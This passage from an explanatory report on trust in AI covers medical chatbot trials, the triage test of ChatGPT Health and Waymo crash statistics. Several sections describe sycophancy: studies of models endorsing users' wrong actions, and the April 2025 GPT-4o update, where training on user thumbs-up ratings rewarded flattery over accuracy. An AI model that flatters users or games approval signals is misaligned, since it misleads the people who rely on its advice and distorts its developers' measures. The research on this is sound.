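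Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Even when the wording correctly marked an answer as doubtful, participants knew too little to improve on it. A patient who learns that a chatbot is unsure can sometimes do better by calling a doctor.

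### What happens when people have to describe the problem

Participants in both studies read an answer to somebody else's question, whereas a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and then work out what the reply means for them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested whether people can do this with a chatbot's help. In the randomised trial, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what kind of care to seek.

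Three of the trial's four groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever source they preferred, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Task | Models alone (average) | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

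People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. The transcripts show that people often left out details the model needed. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition among other suggestions, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. The models could also respond very differently to similar messages. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

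In this trial, the language models alone chose the right level of care slightly more than half the time, while the people using them were mostly wrong. Healthcare Brew (2026), apparently referring to it, reported instead that the models had triaged users incorrectly most of the time. Patients depend on the reliability of the person and the system together, so a company that replaced its trust survey with a medical exam for the model would still not know whether its users get good advice. To measure accuracy, it needs to watch people use the system and score what they decide.

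The trial's participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than people worried about their own symptoms. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Research on real patients by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) on the website 2 Minute Medicine, compared the care that patients intended to seek with the care they got after using an AI symptom checker. The researchers concluded that the checker made patients less uncertain and led them to use health services more appropriately.

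### The launch of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a version of its chatbot that can draw on a person's medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) put the daily number at more than 40 million. By July, the weekly number had risen to more than 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

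These figures show that demand is enormous, so even rare errors matter. If one in a thousand of those 230 million people received dangerous advice in a week, 230,000 people would be at risk. The figures do not measure how often the advice is right, how many people follow it, or whether they would have done better without it. They are also weak evidence of trust. "Health and wellness" includes recipes and insurance paperwork, where people have little to lose, and someone who cannot get a doctor's appointment may ask a chatbot even if they doubt its answers.

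The January figure can't be used to judge ChatGPT Health, because it counts people who used ordinary ChatGPT before the new product existed. Even when early testers had access to the dedicated health space, they held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. OpenAI attributes this to the extra step of switching to the health space.

In its launch statement, OpenAI promises "support that people can trust" and bases that promise on work with more than 260 physicians and on HealthBench, its own test of medical answers, rather than on these numbers. HealthBench scores answers against physician-written criteria, of which it has more than 48,000 according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the model's answers rather than how many people ask. The statement gives no HealthBench score, however, so readers learned how many people used ChatGPT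 for health but not how well it answered them.

### An independent test of triage

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested the product from 9 to 11 January, within days of the announcement. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well it judges how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more.

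The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with measurements such as blood tests and one with only symptoms and history. They sent each version in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race and gender, for a total of 960 messages. Each message asked for one of four recommendations, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had classified every case beforehand. The table covers the 480 responses to cases with a single correct recommendation.

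| Correct recommendation | Correct responses | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The result in the last row led to headlines such as Word and Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. But the 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, all about two conditions. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their supplement that the product under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. They also tested four emergencies that are more obvious: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The product under-triaged these in none of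 128 responses. Including them would lower the rate to 17%, though neither figure estimates how often the product under-triages real emergencies, since that depends on which emergencies people ask about.

Some of the failures are still worrying. One response described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Because the response named the right condition, a test of medical knowledge alone could have missed the error in its advice. The product's crisis message for suicidal users also appeared inconsistently. For a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, it appeared in all 16 variations without test results and in none of the 16 with them.

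OpenAI said at launch that it did not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, and Healthcare Brew repeated this in its coverage of the study. The statement is a weak defence because people who ask how urgently they need care are not asking for either, and OpenAI's announcement lists "appropriate escalation of care" among the qualities that HealthBench measures.

### How the format of the test changed the result

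A better defence concerns the test itself, because its messages told the product to answer with one letter, to use only the information given, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked how much these instructions mattered by giving the basic version of each of the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

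On the four emergency cases behind the 51.6%, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original message and instructions | 17% |
| Patient's own style of writing, reply in prose | 50% |
| Patient's own style of writing, reply with one letter | 21% |

Every prose reply scored as under-triage was in the category "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these replies told the patient to get help the same day and go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. The scoring had no category for conditional advice. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the prose replies made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A real patient could have answered, but the test ended after one message.

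The answer format can also shift the result in the opposite direction. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose replies but in none of the 25 replies where it had to choose a lettered option.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the original rate is not a stable property of leading models. But they did not test ChatGPT Health, and they concede they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. The right answer for the asthma patient is also disputed. A physician who reviewed a sample of the replies for them did not think the patient clearly needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite treatment guidelines and argue that the patient's measurements pointed to impending respiratory failure. Since asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures, much of the headline figure depends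 on who is right.

### Later models

ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini when the Mount Sinai team tested it, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, available to free users, had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians, which reviewed 3,500 answers in all, rated the model's answers higher than the physicians' and found that the model missed fewer warning signs.

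This comparison is much stronger evidence than a usage figure, and it is a demanding one, since few patients get a doctor with unlimited time. But it comes from the company that sells the product, and the physicians rated text rather than what patients did after reading it. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers its automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That is a large improvement by the monitors' standard, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how many problems remain.

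Another comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, covers patients' questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health had done worst. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In each model's 50 responses to high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These rates are far below the 28 in 32 for asthma in January, but the questions were different, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and reports that every version of it beats GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder set of medical tasks.

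None of these later tests repeats the trial by Bean and colleagues with the newer models, so it remains unclear how much their users benefit from the improvement. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest an intermediate step in which researchers script a patient's answers in advance, let the model ask its questions, and then score its advice. This would remove the ban on questions, which distorted the January test, but it would not show whether a frightened person mentions the right symptom or goes to hospital when the chatbot says to.

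## Flattering chatbots and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People in the medical experiments trusted a chatbot's wrong answers almost as much as its right ones. Trust can even rise when a chatbot gives worse advice, if the advice is more pleasant to hear. Someone who asks whether she was right to shout at her sister usually hopes the answer is yes. A sycophantic chatbot says yes whatever happened, and she may conclude that it understands people well. In April 2025, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT, partly because test users had liked it, and began withdrawing it three days later.

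### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model agrees with false statements, which misses some kinds of flattery. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts her statement but still approves of what she did. The researchers call this kind of flattery social sycophancy.

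They gave the models three sets of prompts. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice, which people had already answered. The second was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the person posting. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For each set, they calculated an endorsement rate:

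endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

| Prompts | Models' endorsement rate | Human endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts with a verdict against the poster | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions | 47% | – |

Cheng and colleagues summarise their results as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is evidently a difference of 49 percentage points, because their 51% figure for Reddit posts is a difference from a human rate of zero. According to Stanford (2026), the 49-point figure is an average across the advice requests and the Reddit posts. On the advice requests alone, the difference was 48 points, which means the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

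The human rate of 0% follows from how the researchers selected the posts, so it doesn't show how often people side with a poster in general. The formula also leaves out replies that take no clear position, so only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 replies to advice requests counted. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the models still endorsed users far more than humans did when the researchers tried various ways of counting the other replies.

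The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. They tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Siding with users was therefore common even in chatbots that had not been withdrawn.

### Trust after a single conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, publishing their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants saw a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

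In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after sycophantic replies. Every difference is statistically significant. Trust scores ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The item wording comes from the preprint.

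| Measure | What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | How right or wrong their behaviour was | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | Whether they should apologise, make things better or change themselves | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality | The quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
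| Performance trust | Is dependable, is capable, is consistent, is meticulous | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | Is moral, is truthful, is considerate, has integrity, is genuine, has goodwill | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use again | Likelihood of "using the AI model for similar questions in the future" | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

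Trust rose less, by roughly 6% to 9% in the first experiment and the live chat, but the increases show that a trust score can rise when the answer is worse. In the first two experiments, the sycophantic reply gave the worse verdict by the Reddit readers' standard, yet participants rated its source as more dependable, capable and truthful. These ratings measure perceived trustworthiness, so participants misjudged the quality they were rating.

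The live chat results are less clear-cut because nobody established who was right in the participants' own conflicts. The disapproving chatbot may have condemned some people who had behaved well. Both chatbots' verdicts were set before the conversation began, so there is little reason to think either was the more reliable judge, but participants still rated the agreeable one as more dependable.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap may come from people rating a chatbot lower for criticising them, rather than rating one higher for flattering them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

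Participants gave little sign of noticing the flattery. They often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often with either version. A company could not have found the problem by asking users whether the chatbot was biased.

In the second experiment, participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, by 0.56 points for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust. But labelling the reply as AI or human made no significant difference to how far sycophancy changed their view of the conflict. A company that tracked only trust might misread the lower scores as a sign that users were less influenced by flattery.

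### Criticism of the human baseline

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University published in *Science* in July 2026, accepts the main findings but raises questions about methods and interpretation. Meng objects that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they are also likely to flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A friend who hears about the quarrel with the sister, for example, may well be kinder than a stranger on Reddit.

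Cheng and colleagues concede in their reply that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. They chose strangers with no stake in the dispute because people often see AI as neutral. A second baseline, from paid online workers, gave similar results. The researchers leave open whether friends and relatives would side with the user more or less often than strangers do.

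Meng's objection applies to the estimate of how much more sycophantic AI is than people, not to the experiments on trust, which compare participants who read or heard one verdict with participants who got the opposite one. Those experiments are limited in that all the participants were in the United States and each had only a brief interaction. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who was not involved, said that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model. If so, the effects could be larger in ordinary use, though some users may come to notice the flattery and discount it.

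### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

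For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results of both generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive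 signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds details about the decision. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and discussed the problem on an internal channel.

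The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not good enough, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

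OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version the company had just restored. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish what sycophancy caused, and they were not limited to the few days when HH was available, but they explain why OpenAI came to treat flattery as a safety problem.

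### Why approval ratings could not reveal the fault

The GPT-4o update made the chatbot too flattering, and users who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up. This misleads an A/B test. Suppose 100 users each ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and 50 of them were in the right. Users cannot tell whether the chatbot has judged the quarrel correctly, so they give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that take their side and 50% of replies that don't.

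| Chatbot | Replies that take the user's side | Correct verdicts | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every quarrel correctly | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Always takes the user's side | 100 | 50 | 80 |

If *a* is the share of replies that take the user's side, *p* the chance of a thumbs-up for those replies, and *q* the chance for the others, then:

approval rate = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

The formula does not include accuracy. As long as *p* is larger than *q*, the company can raise its approval rate by making the chatbot agree more often. In the example, approval rises by 15 percentage points while the number of correct verdicts halves. A larger test would only make the company more certain that users preferred the less accurate chatbot.

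The offline evaluations missed the model's flattery because they did not test for it. A model that solves equations perfectly can still praise a terrible business plan. OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

A suitable test would compare the chatbot's verdicts with something other than the user's reaction. OpenAI could have given the old and new models the same disputes with known verdicts, including some in which the user was right, and counted the errors. It could also have described each quarrel twice, once from each side. A chatbot that tells each of two sisters that the other was entirely to blame is wrong at least once, and the tester can detect this without knowing who behaved badly. Another test would pair good and bad business plans and check whether the model's praise differed.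 Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so such tests were feasible well before the update.

### Goodhart's law and trust scores

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A thumbs-up may be a fair sign of a good answer until a company trains a model to get more of them. The model then learns whatever earns a thumbs-up, including flattery. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, describes the same mechanism as a fault in the training reward, which teaches a model to win favourable feedback from people instead of giving accurate information.

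A company that never trained on user ratings could still end up with a flattering chatbot by building several versions and releasing the one users liked best. If the versions differ in both accuracy and flattery, the most popular one may be ahead because of either. OpenAI trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also made user approval the deciding factor when it chose to release the version called HH.

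The same would apply to a trust questionnaire. Suppose a company promised its managers a bonus for raising users' average trust by half a point on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues raised trust by about that much without improving the advice. Longer explanations might help too, as they did with GPT-3.5. The managers could earn the bonus without intending to deceive anyone, by keeping the changes that raised the score.

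OpenAI's experience is good evidence for this mechanism but not proof. OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, which would isolate the effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the teams who investigated found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

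OpenAI's first remedy did not fully address the problem. In its initial account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. That may help when people eventually discover that the advice was bad. But a woman who never apologises to her sister, and never learns how her sister saw it, could be satisfied with the chatbot for years.

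In its second account, OpenAI went further and changed its criteria for release. It promised to treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Under these rules, users' approval alone should no longer be enough for a release. The rules don't specify how much sycophancy would block one, so their effect depends largely on how the company applies them when a popular model does badly.

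### When user approval is informative

User approval does carry information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it would be foolish to ignore thousands of people who call an answer useless. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". An accurate chatbot is also not much use if people can't bear to consult it, and Meng, in the letter that Simanaitis quotes, says that reducing sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic and less usable.

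Approval is most informative when users can check the result. If a programmer rates an answer after running the code, or a cook rates a recipe after baking the cake, the rating partly measures accuracy. The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this pattern, since people came to follow the accurate chatbot only when they learned the correct answers. Approval is also a good measure when the user's taste is the standard, as with the style of a birthday poem or the length of a summary.

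A user's rating is least informative when the answer is about their own conduct and they haven't yet seen the consequences. Ratings also miss harm to other people, who can't rate the answer. Heavy use is a poor sign that a user is doing well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied ChatGPT users, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used it most. This doesn't show that use caused the harm, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often.

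Users helped to expose the April update. Test users had liked it, but the company's most vocal users hated it within two days. One possible reason is that people enjoy a single warm reply but recognise a pattern when they see absurd praise in one conversation after another or compare their replies with other people's. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests another reason, as it found that people viewed a chatbot more negatively when it was obsequious and more positively when it was excited, but that uncritical agreement had no clear effect. Complaints may therefore alert a company to grovelling praise but not to a chatbot that calmly agrees with everything, so a company that relied on them could fix the tone and leave the bad advice.

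Improving a model can also make users like it less. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to the experts Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted, safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT sent staff a message saying that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

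### How developers test for sycophancy

By 2026, developers were reporting sycophancy separately when they released a model. In the document that accompanied Claude Sonnet 5 in June, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" from the previous version, Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Measuring excessive criticism is important because Goodhart's law applies to sycophancy tests too. The Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used all had a verdict against the poster, so a model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score on them. The disapproving chatbot in their live experiment would have done very well. A developer who trained only against agreement could produce a model that is harsh to people who did nothing wrong.

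The choice of test also affects which model looks worst. SycEval measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and it ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT tests open-ended personal advice, including whether a model validates users and accepts their framing of a problem, and it ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues argue from this contrast that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours under one name. OpenAI reported that it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, but on ELEPHANT it remained substantially sycophantic. Both results could be correct if the changes mainly reduced kinds of flattery that ELEPHANT doesn't measure.

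Researchers have studied some kinds of sycophancy much more than others. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly give way to a user's factual error. Only five covered models that protect a user's feelings by softening or avoiding criticism, and one covered models that quietly lower their standards or defer to a user's supposed ability. In their survey of 106 experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Most recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but the experts were divided over softened feedback and a deferential tone.

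A claim that a new model is less sycophantic is hard to interpret unless the developer describes the test. The model may no longer agree when a user insists that Nice is the capital of France, but still agree when she says she was right to shout at her sister.

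## Driverless cars: low public trust and measured crash rates

Many ChatGPT users preferred a version that flattered them, but people can also distrust a system that works well. Most Americans say they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Yet Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, reports 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and an outside study found nearly the same reduction.

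### What Americans tell pollsters

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly surveys drivers about riding in self-driving vehicles. In its 2025 survey, apparently the latest, 13% of drivers said they would trust riding in one, 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure, the radio station KQAK reported in *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*. Earlier results appeared in Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) and CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). Automotive Fleet also reported the shares who were afraid in 2022 and 2023.

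| AAA survey | Would trust | Afraid | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19% | About 75% | 4% |
| 2018 | – | 73% | – |
| 2022 | 15% | 55% | – |
| 2023 | – | 68% | – |
| 2024 | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| 2025 | 13% | 61% | 26% |

Trust and fear were both lower in 2025 than in 2017 because many more people were unsure. That increase could reflect a change in the answer options as well as in opinion. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey: 13% Would Trust a Self-Driving Car*. The rise from 9% to 13% may therefore be partly chance.

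AAA's question fits the 1995 definition of trust better than most questions about chatbots, because a passenger risks injury. But "afraid" describes a feeling, and many people who are afraid of flying still board planes. AAA's club in Oregon and Idaho also describes the vehicle as having no pedals or steering wheel, and few respondents are likely to have seen such a car.

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center instead asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would feel in a driverless car. Of these, 71% expected to feel little or no comfort, and 7% expected to be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Among people who had ridden in one, the latter share was 40%. Riding in one may reassure people, but people who were never nervous are also more likely to ride.

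Some opposition to driverless cars has little to do with crashes. About 85% of Americans expect the cars to eliminate jobs, according to The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026). TechYes (2026) reports another poll in which 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi, and assurances about safety barely changed the results.

### Waymo's crash figures

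Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes its crash rates beside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from its published reductions in crash rates.

| Outcome of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
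|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals treat crashes as independent random events and the human rate as exact. The last interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes. By the same method, a fleet that averaged anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury, so one or two missing reports could matter.

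Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

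It also divides the human injury rate by 0.68, raising it by almost half, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would be smaller, but it would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's figure with human *crashes* per mile would make Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high as it should relative to the human rate.

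The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Careful driving gives only limited protection against being hit from behind.

### Studies by insurers and outside researchers

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports that operators had filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They needed to do this because operators also had to report trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot.

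They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. The rate is 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% by the method used above. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's own figure.

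The researchers may have judged the crashes too leniently, since the companies write the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model classify similar reports from their descriptions alone. Among crashes where the operator had named a police agency, the model classified 46% as too minor to report because the descriptions never mentioned the police. But even if the IIHS count were doubled to 128 crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate. Many human drivers also don't report crashes that they should, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

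The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Local results can also depend heavily on the measure. Waymo, whose figure covers different years and kinds of crash, reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

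The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving recent models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. Waymo's involvement makes this study less independent than the IIHS one.

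### Comparing the surveys with the crash data

AAA asked respondents about self-driving vehicles in general, while the crash rates cover one company's fleet in a few cities. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates for two other robotaxi companies, Cruise and Zoox. It found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. An American with no robotaxis nearby could reasonably answer "unsure."

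A survey in Los Angeles County fits the data better, because Waymo is the only robotaxi service there and the question named it. In spring 2026, only 9% of 1,280 residents considered autonomous vehicles such as Waymo "safe" or "very safe" from accidents, while 27% said the same of private vehicles, according to the USC Schaeffer Institute's *Rise of the Machines*. Yet Waymo reports 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles than human drivers. In 67 million miles there, no crash set off the airbags in a Waymo car, compared with about 67 expected at the human rate.

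Many residents therefore seem to underestimate Waymo's safety, but the survey doesn't prove that they do. Some may have been thinking of what other drivers might do around a Waymo, and others may have compared Waymo with their own driving. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver probably crashes less often than average. Waymo says it cannot calculate a local crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

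The data also leave out some driving conditions. Waymo did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The five cities in the data get little snow.

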